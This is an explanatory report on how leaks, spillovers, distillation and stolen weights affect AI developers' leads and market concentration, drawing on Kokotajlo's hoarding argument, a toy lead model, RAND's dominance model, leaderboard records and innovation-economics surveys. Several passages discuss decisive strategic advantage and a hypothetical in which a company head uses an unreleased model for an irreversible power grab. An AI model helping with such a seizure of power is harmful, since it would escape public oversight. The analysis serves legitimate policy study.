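# How information flow and leaks shape competition and concentration among AI developers

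## What AI developers know, and what it means to monopolise AI

Information flow between AI developers is the passage of technical knowledge from the company that produced it to other companies, governments or the public. Some of it is deliberate, as when researchers publish papers or companies put finished models online for anyone to download. Some happens through ordinary business, such as when an engineer changes employer or a competitor studies a product's answers. The rest comes from theft and accident. Economists and lawyers have long studied how knowledge spreads in older industries, largely because firms may invest less in research if rivals can use the results for free. Another worry with AI is that one company or a handful of people could gain exclusive control of the most powerful systems. A common reply is that AI companies can't keep their technical knowledge secret for long.

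A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trade the top places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of test scores, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month and claimed that it beat Anthropic's strongest model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Baidu also train large models. The field has few companies, but they release models often. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted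 44 proprietary models released by four companies between January and mid-November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training material well, and later rounds of training reward it for good answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code.

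Making a model's weights takes training compute, data, algorithms and engineering experience. Training compute is the amount of calculation involved, which developers get from many thousands of specialised chips. The data includes text, program code, images and, increasingly, problems whose answers a machine can check. The algorithms are the design of the model and the rules for adjusting its weights. Engineering experience is harder to write down, and includes knowing how to mix the data, how to keep the chips busy when some fail, and when to give up on a training run that is going wrong.

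Know-how lets a developer get more from the same compute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the AI race, cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. Know-how accounts for only part of that drop, because the estimate also reflects cheaper hardware. Leaks can spread know-how, but they can't transfer chips, capital or customers, which economists call complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides an idea to profit from it. Anthropic alone has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

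### Five things that can escape

A leak can reveal as little as the fact that something is possible. With o1, previewed in September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering did far better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and kept the training method secret, but DeepSeek had a model of comparable performance by January 2025, as Abiri recounts. A developer that knows only that something is possible must still find the method, and then needs the compute, data and staff to carry it out. But it can put its whole research budget into a direction it knows will work. It is hard to tell from outside how much of DeepSeek's speed came from o1's example and how much from work it already had under way.

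A method is the procedure itself, as described in a published paper or a stolen document. In 2023 an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI development, a breach that Abiri lists among the reasons leads erode. The recipient of a method must still supply compute and data, and usually has to rediscover details that the document leaves out. Methods also include knowledge of failures. A developer that learns which training runs failed can skip them, and skipping a single run at the frontier may save a great deal of money.

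Tacit skill is what people can do but cannot fully write down. It moves with them when they change jobs, but the new employer still has to provide chips, data and colleagues, and one engineer rarely knows the whole system. The law mostly allows employees to take this skill with them. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, treats facts that an employee has memorised as possible trade secrets, but not the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" that the employee developed on the job. That line is blurry in AI, where the same engineer may leave with both an exact setting for how fast to adjust a model's weights, which is a fact, and a good feel for choosing such settings, which is a skill.

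Competitors can also learn from a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start with, some compute and a well-chosen set of questions. It gets the behaviour those questions draw out but not the training recipe that produced it, and it can only copy models it can query.

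Weights are the most complete form of transfer, because a recipient needs only chips to run them and engineers to keep the service up, with no research. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers built a family of derivative models on them. But weights do not include the training data or the experience needed to build the next version, and newer models quickly take over the market. For example, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter that Yeni Şafak describes. Stolen weights therefore lose commercial value fast, but they lose their usefulness for purposes such as breaking into computers much more slowly. This difference matters more for questions of power than for questions of market share.

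Developers take the danger seriously, at least in their formal disclosures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors include hackers, state-sponsored groups, people who take jobs under false identities to reach proprietary information, and employees pressured to pass it on.

### Spillovers, secrets and hoarding

In economics, a spillover occurs when one firm produces knowledge and another uses it without paying its full value. Spillovers need not involve wrongdoing. A rival benefits from one when it reads a published paper or hires a well-trained engineer.

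A trade secret is a narrower, legal category. The guide to trade secrets from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists three conditions that most countries apply. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant trade; it must have commercial value because it is secret; and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using passwords and confidentiality agreements. Knowledge of failed experiments can qualify, since it would save a competitor from repeating them.

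Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention. In return, the inventor gets an exclusive right, generally for up to 20 years, which holds even against someone who later has the same idea independently. Copyright, like trade secrecy, needs no registration, but it protects only the particular expression, such as the text of a program, not the idea behind it. A trade secret can last indefinitely but gives no exclusive right. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a competitor may lawfully reach the same result through its own research or by buying a product and taking it apart, and protection ends once the secret is public.

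The law therefore protects AI developers' five kinds of information very unevenly. Unpublished methods and closely held weights fit the definition well. Proof of possibility does not, because the developer reveals it by selling the product. Employees keep their skills when they leave. Outputs go to every paying customer, so developers rely more on their terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs.

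Hoarding means keeping a discovery inside the firm instead of publishing or selling it. It overlaps with trade secrecy, but a firm can license a trade secret to others, and courts may refuse to treat a hoarded discovery as a trade secret if the firm guarded it carelessly. Firms outside AI hoard too. Pooley (2013), in *Trade Secrets*, called secrecy the form of protection that businesses use most, ahead of patents and copyright. A firm's leak rate is the share of its hoarded knowledge that reaches rivals in a given period.

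Information can also remain a secret in law when several firms hold it, provided each guards it. Three frontier developers could all know a training trick that no one else knows, because they found it separately or hired one another's staff. If knowledge spreads only among those developers, it shortens their leads over one another but doesn't help other companies catch up.

### Measuring concentration

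Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. In the example on the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, so the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly would score 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms would score close to zero. US competition agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

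Suppose a leak lets a fifth company catch up with those four, and customers divide equally among the five. The index drops to 5 × 400 = 2,000, so the agencies would still call the market highly concentrated, even though it has gained a serious competitor. It takes six equal firms to bring the index below the threshold, at about 1,667.

A company can also gain know-how by buying a rival for its staff and methods, which raises the index. In an example from ProMarket (2024), a firm with 15 percent of the market merges with one that has 10 percent, and the index rises from 1,800 to 2,100.

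### Three claims about leaks

People who say that leaks will prevent an AI monopoly may mean that leaks shorten the leader's technical lead, make the market less concentrated, or stop a small group from using AI to take power. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

Even the claim about leads needs care, because "lead" has two senses. It can mean a lead in time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or a lead in ideas, which is how much more the leader knows or can do at one moment. Abiri, arguing that leads in AI do not last, cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on that site shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Each figure measures the gap at one moment, and converting it into months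 takes a separate measurement. Abiri also cites a gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This is weaker evidence because the best models were by then near the top of the scale, where gaps close regardless of what rivals have learned. Neither comparison shows how much of the change came from leaks rather than from the other causes that Abiri names, such as cheaper computing and the Chinese firms' own inventions.

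Sales can be concentrated even when the technical lead is short. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. A firm with 65 percent of a market adds 4,225 points to the HHI by itself. Vercel may not be typical, and an HHI based on traffic would be quite different from one based on spending.

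In a hypothetical example of the reverse case, two developers hold 60 and 40 percent of a market, for an HHI of 5,200. The weights of a year-old model leak, and ten small companies start to sell cheap access to it. The old model is good enough for most customers' routine work, so each newcomer wins 5 percent of the market, while the original two fall to 30 and 20 percent. The HHI drops to 900 + 400 + 250 = 1,550. The runner-up learns nothing new from the old weights, so the leader's technical lead over it is unchanged.

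Market shares also don't measure power, because they don't show who can use a company's best system or who inside the company decides. Even in a crowded market, a few people can have exclusive access to the most capable AI. OpenAI sells its general models widely but offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS, which also reported that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. There are good safety reasons for that restriction, but it means that a buyer's choice among several chatbots doesn't show who has the strongest tool for attacking software.

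Control within a firm can also be concentrated in a few people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registers its shares for public sale, describes a share structure that gives a company made up of the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. An independent trust generally elects most of the board. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, since together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The HHI doesn't measure this kind of concentration and would be the same if a thousand people shared those votes, though voting control of a business falls far short of political power.

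A small group could use AI to do something irreversible even if leads were short and the market dispersed. Suppose there are six equal developers, each within three months of the best. If the head of one has sole use of an unreleased model and needs only six weeks to carry out such a plan, the other five will catch up too late. But if an engineer at that company finds out and tells the authorities, and they step in, the attempt fails, even though no rival has learned a method and no customer has changed supplier.

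That engineer is a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. The report is also a leak, but unlike the leaks of know-how described above, it reveals what a company is doing rather than how to do it. The two kinds of leak can overlap, since a public warning that a company has built a system with an alarming ability also shows competitors that the ability is achievable. Often they don't overlap, because a rival that has obtained a training method has every reason to keep quiet about it. Know-how can therefore pass steadily from one developer to the next while legislators and the public learn nothing about what any of them is building.

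## How hoarding, sharing and leaking change the length of a lead

How far one AI developer can get ahead depends partly on how much of its progress it makes by itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about this.

Hanson argues from how innovation usually works. A firm can sometimes do well with a small, secretive team, because one clever idea can make a big difference to one product. But big ideas are rare, and most of the value comes from many small improvements found through practical work. The wider the range of things a system has to do, the less any one improvement matters. This is why nations grow more steadily than firms, and why a big nation that stopped sharing ideas would mostly hurt itself. Hanson thinks that an AI able to do nearly every mental task that matters to an economy would be more like a nation than a product. Many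 teams would contribute to it and share their tools, so none would be far ahead.

Yudkowsky thinks a small team that shares little could make much bigger and more general discoveries than this history suggests, perhaps because those discoveries would come more from mathematics and basic theory. He took it as confirmation when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program that beat a Go champion. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, so a big jump by a small team was not unusual. He asked for a dataset of software projects showing that some AI innovations are larger or more general than the rest. He didn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, but he thought it got more attention than it deserved.

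### Kokotajlo's argument for hoarding

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted a picture much like Hanson's in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), but argued that one developer could still pull far ahead. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world, whether or not the holder tries to. Kokotajlo started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

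Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Companies already have leads of about a year, but it is unclear whether a leader could keep one.

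To show how, he used a toy model in which each project makes discoveries and either hoards or publishes them. Every project can use the published ideas, so the one with the most hoarded ideas has the most in total, even though the rest of the world together discovers more. It also makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, so the gap between them grows.

Leaks could spoil this, but Kokotajlo expected them to speed up only a little, because however fast the research went, the leakers and spies would still be humans working in much the same companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and still took four more years to make its own. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He wasn't very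 confident in the argument, but he put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, even if Christiano was right about the pace.

In his scenario, spying, selling and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because ten to a hundred times six months is 5 to 50 years. About half of the corrected range falls short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

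Christiano objected that hoarding is expensive because a developer pays for chips, energy and other firms' technology by selling its own. A project that keeps everything to itself earns less and should fall behind rivals that sell their technology and reinvest the revenue. Kokotajlo answered that rich backers can cover a laboratory's losses for years, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind. That worked while AI earned little. If rivals were growing quickly by selling AI, the same backing would buy a smaller share of the world's chips each year. But a developer can hoard ideas and still earn money by selling access to a model while keeping the methods behind it secret, as frontier developers now do.

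### Ideas and time

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn the central step of his argument because, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 100 hoarded ideas is 90 ideas ahead of a rival with 10, no matter how long the rival takes to catch up. When everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

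In his revised toy model, each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader starts with more and adds to them faster, so the gap in ideas keeps widening. But the gap in time stays constant, because the follower goes through the same growth a fixed time later. If the leader has e^(gt) ideas at time t, the follower has e^(g(t − T)), where T is the delay.

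Kokotajlo compares one AI developer's lead over another to the gap between two identical cars accelerating one after the other on the slip road to a motorway. If they start three seconds apart and both accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the front car is 21 metres ahead five seconds after it sets off and 51 metres ahead after ten seconds, though the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

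Real developers don't hoard everything. Kokotajlo next supposed that the leader gets 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and 90 percent from public discoveries. In the analogy, a strong wind now pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 percent of the front car's acceleration. The wind barely changes the distance between the cars, but both go much faster, so the second car covers that distance sooner. A gap of 50 metres takes five seconds to cross at 10 metres a second, but only half a second at 100 metres a second.

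A lead measured in time shrinks automatically when general progress speeds up, unless the leader is responsible for much of that progress. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo only partly retracted his conclusion. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage. A commenter asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" on this point and said there was probably a better one based on ideas. This is a serious gap in the retraction, because the lead in ideas can grow a lot while the lead in time stays the same or shrinks.

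### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Public research produces p ideas a year, which everyone can use. The leader makes another h discoveries a year and hoards them. Each year a share L of the hoard reaches the follower, either because it leaks or because the follower rediscovers the same things. If H is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, then

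rate of change of H = h − L × H

The hoard grows until the follower gains as many of the leader's ideas each year as the leader adds. At that point H equals h/L, which is the lead in ideas. Both companies now gain p + h ideas a year, though the follower gets some of them late. It needs H/(p + h) years to reach the leader's current level. If s stands for h/(p + h), the private share of the leader's progress, the lead in time is

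s / L

Suppose a leader makes 10 private discoveries a year on top of 90 public ones, so s is 10 percent. Suppose also that a secret lasts 12 months on average, which is close to what the economist Edwin Mansfield found for new products and processes in other industries. L is then 1 per year, and the leader is 10 ideas ahead, or 1.2 months at 100 ideas a year. The lead grows to 3.6 months if 30 percent of the leader's progress is private, and to 12 months if all of it is. In the long run, the leader can't be further ahead than the average secret lasts, no matter how good its researchers are.

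In these terms, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about s. Hanson expects it to be small for any one team, while Yudkowsky thinks it could be close to 100 percent. Kokotajlo's claim about leaks and spies concerns L.

If all research were ten times faster, there would be 900 public ideas and 100 private ones a year. On the first day the follower would still be 10 ideas behind, but it could close that gap in about four days instead of 1.2 months. What happens after that depends on L.

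If L stays at 1, the leader's hoard builds up again. The leader is about 12 days ahead after three months and 25 days ahead after a year, and its lead eventually returns to 1.2 months. It is then 100 ideas ahead, ten times as many as before. If L also rises tenfold, the leader stays 10 ideas and about four days ahead.

In practice, L combines leaks and rediscovery. If each accounts for half of L at the start, and only rediscovery speeds up as research gets faster, L rises from 1 to 5.5 and the lead in time settles at about a week. Even if rediscovery made up only a tenth of L at the start, the lead would fall by nearly half, to 19 days.

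| Situation | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 10 | 1.2 months |
| Just after all research speeds up tenfold | 10 | 4 days |
| Later, if L hasn't changed | 100 | 1.2 months |
| Later, if half of L is rediscovery and only that half speeds up | 18 | 1 week |
| Later, if all of L speeds up tenfold | 10 | 4 days |
| Later, if only the leader's private research speeds up | 100 | 6.3 months |

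The model assumes that all ideas are equally valuable and that the follower has no secrets of its own, and it leaves out chips and money. It also holds h constant, whereas in Kokotajlo's version a bigger stock of ideas produces new ideas faster.

### Which case automated research resembles

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, is the most likely cause of a speed-up on this scale. People who expect L to stay about the same point out that leaks depend on human behaviour, such as changing jobs, talking too freely or gaining a colleague's trust. A commenter on Kokotajlo's retraction argued that if the ability to keep secrets stays constant while research accelerates, it gets easier to hoard more ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure that it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. In the model above, hoarding eventually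 does outweigh it, but the lead takes just over two years to recover 90 percent of its old length, which is a long time when research runs ten times faster. If research keeps accelerating, the lead, measured in time, may never recover.

L might rise because rediscovery is itself research, so anything that speeds up research also speeds up rediscovery. A rival with similar automated researchers could work out in weeks what used to take it most of a year. It would also have some idea where to look, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI showed what o1 could do.

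The second case seems closer to the truth among frontier developers with similar systems and enough chips to run their own experiments. For a company without such systems, leaks will still arrive at the old human pace while the leader's hoard grows at the pace of automated research. If only the leader has automated research, the last row of the table applies and its lead grows to about six months. This situation can't last forever, because the methods for automating research can also leak or be rediscovered.

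The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders can rarely tell how a rival caught up. When two companies release models with the same new ability a few months apart, the second may have worked out the method itself, hired someone who knew it, or learned from a rumour where to look. L would rise with the speed of research in the first case but perhaps not in the other two. AI could also make spying easier or harder, and Kokotajlo said in 2019 that he didn't know which.

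### RAND's model of economic dominance

In February 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a more elaborate model of a related problem. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people can, produces lasting economic dominance. His model has two competing economies, which he calls blocs, rather than individual companies. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it.

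These gaps feed one another. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. Without the temporary head start that begins each simulation, the equation for quality is

rate of change of quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × usage gap

Here β measures how much a bloc learns by using its AI. Imitation enters mainly through λx. If λx is negative, the follower's copying and its own efforts narrow the gap; at −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can catch up, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. Similarly, λz describes how the gap in use changes, and it covers factors including licensing and imitation.

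Imitation also affects how large λx can get. Sytsma supposes that only the leader has automated AI research, which makes its software progress four times as fast. He assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after imitation and other spillovers. Normal software progress is about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, so the upper limit on λx is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and if only a twentieth survived, the limit would be about 0.1 and intelligence explosions in the model would be much weaker.

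A lead can reinforce itself even when imitation works. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, where ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. At the fastest rates of catch-up that Sytsma considers, −0.30 for quality and −0.36 for use, λx × λz is only 0.108. He has no evidence to narrow down β and ρ, so he draws each at random between 0 and 1. β × ρ exceeds 0.108 in about two-thirds of these draws, so in this part of the model a lead usually reinforces itself even when imitation is strongest.

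In this model, the initial length of a lead matters less than what happens to it afterwards. Across the full set of simulations, the two blocs converged only about 20 percent of the time. Between 39 and 62 percent of runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could respond. Of those extreme cases, 96 percent had a positive λx. Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 hardly changed how often the blocs converged, but it made the extreme cases more common, raising their share from 46 to 62 percent where investment responded quickly.

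These percentages are shares of assumed settings, not probabilities, and Sytsma warns against reading them as forecasts. He bases his range for the speed of imitation on estimates of how quickly the value of firms' past research wears off. Even his fastest setting, a λx of −0.30, corresponds roughly to an L of 0.3 in the simpler model, so secrets would last more than three years on average. Whole economies may well absorb technology that slowly, but AI companies have been catching up with one another much faster. The model also has only two blocs, so it can't show what happens when engineers or methods move between companies in the same country.

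### How often the top model has changed

Public releases offer a rough check on these models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into a single score, and in July 2026 Epoch AI published a count of how long each top-scoring model had led. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to hold the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's 98 days.

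Companies often overtake their own models, so seven weeks isn't the typical lead of one company over another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed in front for 194 days in total, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those 194 days don't measure how far ahead OpenAI was, because a company that keeps improving can stay in front for years while its nearest rival is never more than three months behind.

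A better measure is how long a rival takes to pass a particular model. Google needed 98 days to pass OpenAI's o1. After Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI passed it in 23 days with GPT-5.2, by 0.3 points.

Many of the changes at the top were about that small. Epoch AI counts any increase, even one well within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but in Epoch AI's later table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, the two companies' best models tied at 53 in September. These near-ties suggest that the leading companies are very close, but they make the count of 17 a poor guide to how often anyone gained a real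 advantage.

Leads have become shorter since GPT-4. Part of this may be the automatic shrinking that Kokotajlo described. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That speed-up would cut GPT-4's 352-day lead to about 150 days, which is still well above any lead since. Leads also began shortening before reasoning models arrived, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led for only 84 days when o1-mini replaced it. GPT-4 may simply have been unusually far ahead at launch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers both that explanation and the alternative that competition has become much fiercer.

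We can't tell from the record how much leaks contributed. A lead of 98 days, or 3.2 months, fits the simple model if secrets last 12 months and 27 percent of the leader's progress is private, or if secrets last six months and 54 percent is private. It would also fit if nothing leaked and rivals worked out the same ideas on their own. The record is compatible with a large private share if secrets don't last, although Hanson's side can fairly claim that no company has stayed far ahead for long since GPT-4.

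Converting scores into time introduces its own errors. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so the trend over two years can be a poor guide to the gap at a particular moment.

All these dates are for public releases, and a developer may have something better in-house. Epoch AI's data includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but has no scores for either. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. If a leader holds back its best model for three months and its rivals release theirs immediately, its real lead is three months longer than the gap between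 release dates.

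## How fast know-how reached rivals in other industries, and what that did to investment

Economists have measured leaks in other industries mostly by asking research managers what their rivals knew and when. The best-known figures come from a survey of 100 American firms that Mansfield published in 1985. Rivals usually learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of what it was and how it worked within about a year.

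That second figure is the 12 months used in the lead model above. It varied little between industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), who ran a larger survey, report that in nine of the ten industries Mansfield covered, the median firm said rivals understood a new product within six to twelve months. But these are estimates by managers who can't observe what competitors know, so they could be too high or too low.

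James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan found longer delays in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), which used citations to time the spread of ideas. When one firm's scientists cited another firm's papers, the most common delay was a little over three years. For patents, it was nearly five years. This doesn't contradict Mansfield, because a citation appears only after someone has learned of an idea, done further work with it and written up the result.

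### From knowing to copying

A firm that understands a rival's product still has to make its own version. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of how much this costs and how long it takes, which Mansfield later summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitation for the other 14. The costs included research, prototypes, plant and the start of marketing. They measured time from the beginning of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

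On average, imitating a product cost 65 percent as much as developing the original and took 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the original development cost. For about one product in seven it was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Its patents didn't reveal that know-how, and rivals couldn't easily get it elsewhere.

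Together, these two studies suggest that a leak revealing only what a firm is trying to develop could remove most of its lead. Suppose a firm takes three years to develop a product, and a rival needs 70 percent as long, or about 25 months, to match it. If the rival starts when the product goes on sale, it arrives about 25 months late. If it hears of the project 15 months in and starts at once, it arrives only about four months late. The actual delay would be longer, because the rival can't take apart a product that doesn't exist yet.

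The Yale survey, a larger study by Levin and colleagues, collected answers about copying from 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. In most industries, the typical manager thought that duplicating a major innovation well enough to affect the market would take one to three years. An ordinary unpatented product usually took six to twelve months to duplicate.

The managers also estimated how many firms could imitate a major new product. The most common answer was three to five, so even in ordinary manufacturing, leaked knowledge was useful to only a few competitors. If the leader and these imitators shared a market equally, the HHI would be between 1,667 and 2,500, which could be above or below the American threshold for high concentration.

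Industries where imitation was cheaper tended to be less concentrated. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, called this relationship "surprisingly close". The 1981 study also found that products that were cheap to copy were more likely to attract an imitator within four years. However, the data covered few industries, and part of the pattern may have another explanation, such as small, simple factories that could both make imitation cheap and allow an industry to have many firms.

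New technology can also concentrate an industry even when nothing is secret. Mansfield asked 24 firms about more than 65 major innovations in chemicals, petroleum, steel and drugs. In chemicals and petroleum, most of the new processes raised the minimum efficient scale, which is the smallest plant size that achieves the lowest cost per unit. A small competitor might know how such a process worked but be unable to afford the plant. New products had less of a concentrating effect, as fewer than half of them increased the combined market share of the four largest firms.

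### What firms relied on for protection

If rivals could learn so much within a year or two, firms must have had other ways to profit from research. Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate several kinds of protection, both for processes (ways of making something) and for products (the things sold). The scale ran from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Protection | New processes | New products |
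|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning quickly from production experience | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Managers rated being first, and improving quickly afterwards, well above legal protection. The drug industry was the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled in which a majority considered product patents more effective than every alternative. Elsewhere, competitors could usually "invent around" a patent by reaching the same result in a slightly different way. In Mansfield's sample, competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of copying by only 11 percent.

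Secrecy worked better for processes than for products because a firm has to show customers what it sells. The same is true in AI, where a training method is a process and the finished model is a product.

Managers' ratings for lead time were almost unrelated to how long copying took, and any correlation across individual managers was below 0.15. Levin and colleagues suggested that a firm can profit from being first even where rivals can copy it quickly and cheaply, so a short lead is poor evidence that an innovation was unprofitable.

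The next large American survey found secrecy to be much more important. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the results of the survey, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers conducted in 1994 at 1,478 industrial research laboratories. They asked what share of a firm's recent innovations each method had effectively protected, rather than asking for ratings on a seven-point scale. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50 percent, and patents scored lowest of the main methods. For processes, secrecy scored clearly highest.

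Cohen and colleagues compared the two surveys across 33 matching industries, using only large firms from their own sample. Secrecy did not rank first or second for protecting products in any of these industries in the Yale survey, but it did in 24 of them by 1994. They couldn't explain the change. The surveys used different scales, which might account for some of it, but firms in a separate 1995 survey of 236, which used a scale like Yale's, also rated secrecy just behind lead time. Japanese managers who answered the same questions as the Americans rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so its importance may depend on a country's business culture as well as its technology.

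A score of 50 percent means that secrecy protected half of a firm's innovations, which could be much more or less than half of their value. Cohen and colleagues point out that a tenth of a firm's innovations might account for 90 percent of the total value. Secrecy could fail for most minor improvements and still protect the few valuable innovations, or the reverse.

### Whether leaks discourage research

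In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued, in Mansfield's summary, that a firm has little or no reason to innovate if others can copy the result for much less than it cost to develop. Suppose an innovation costs $100 million to develop and $65 million to copy, in line with the average ratio in the 1981 study. If competition pushes prices down until the copier only just recovers its $65 million, and the innovator sells the same amount at the same price, the innovator loses $35 million.

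The firms in Mansfield's sample kept innovating anyway. In some cases imitators faced other obstacles, such as the lack of a well-known brand. More often the innovators expected to make enough money before imitators arrived, or despite them. But the sample includes only projects that firms went ahead with, so it can't show how many others they dropped for fear of being copied.

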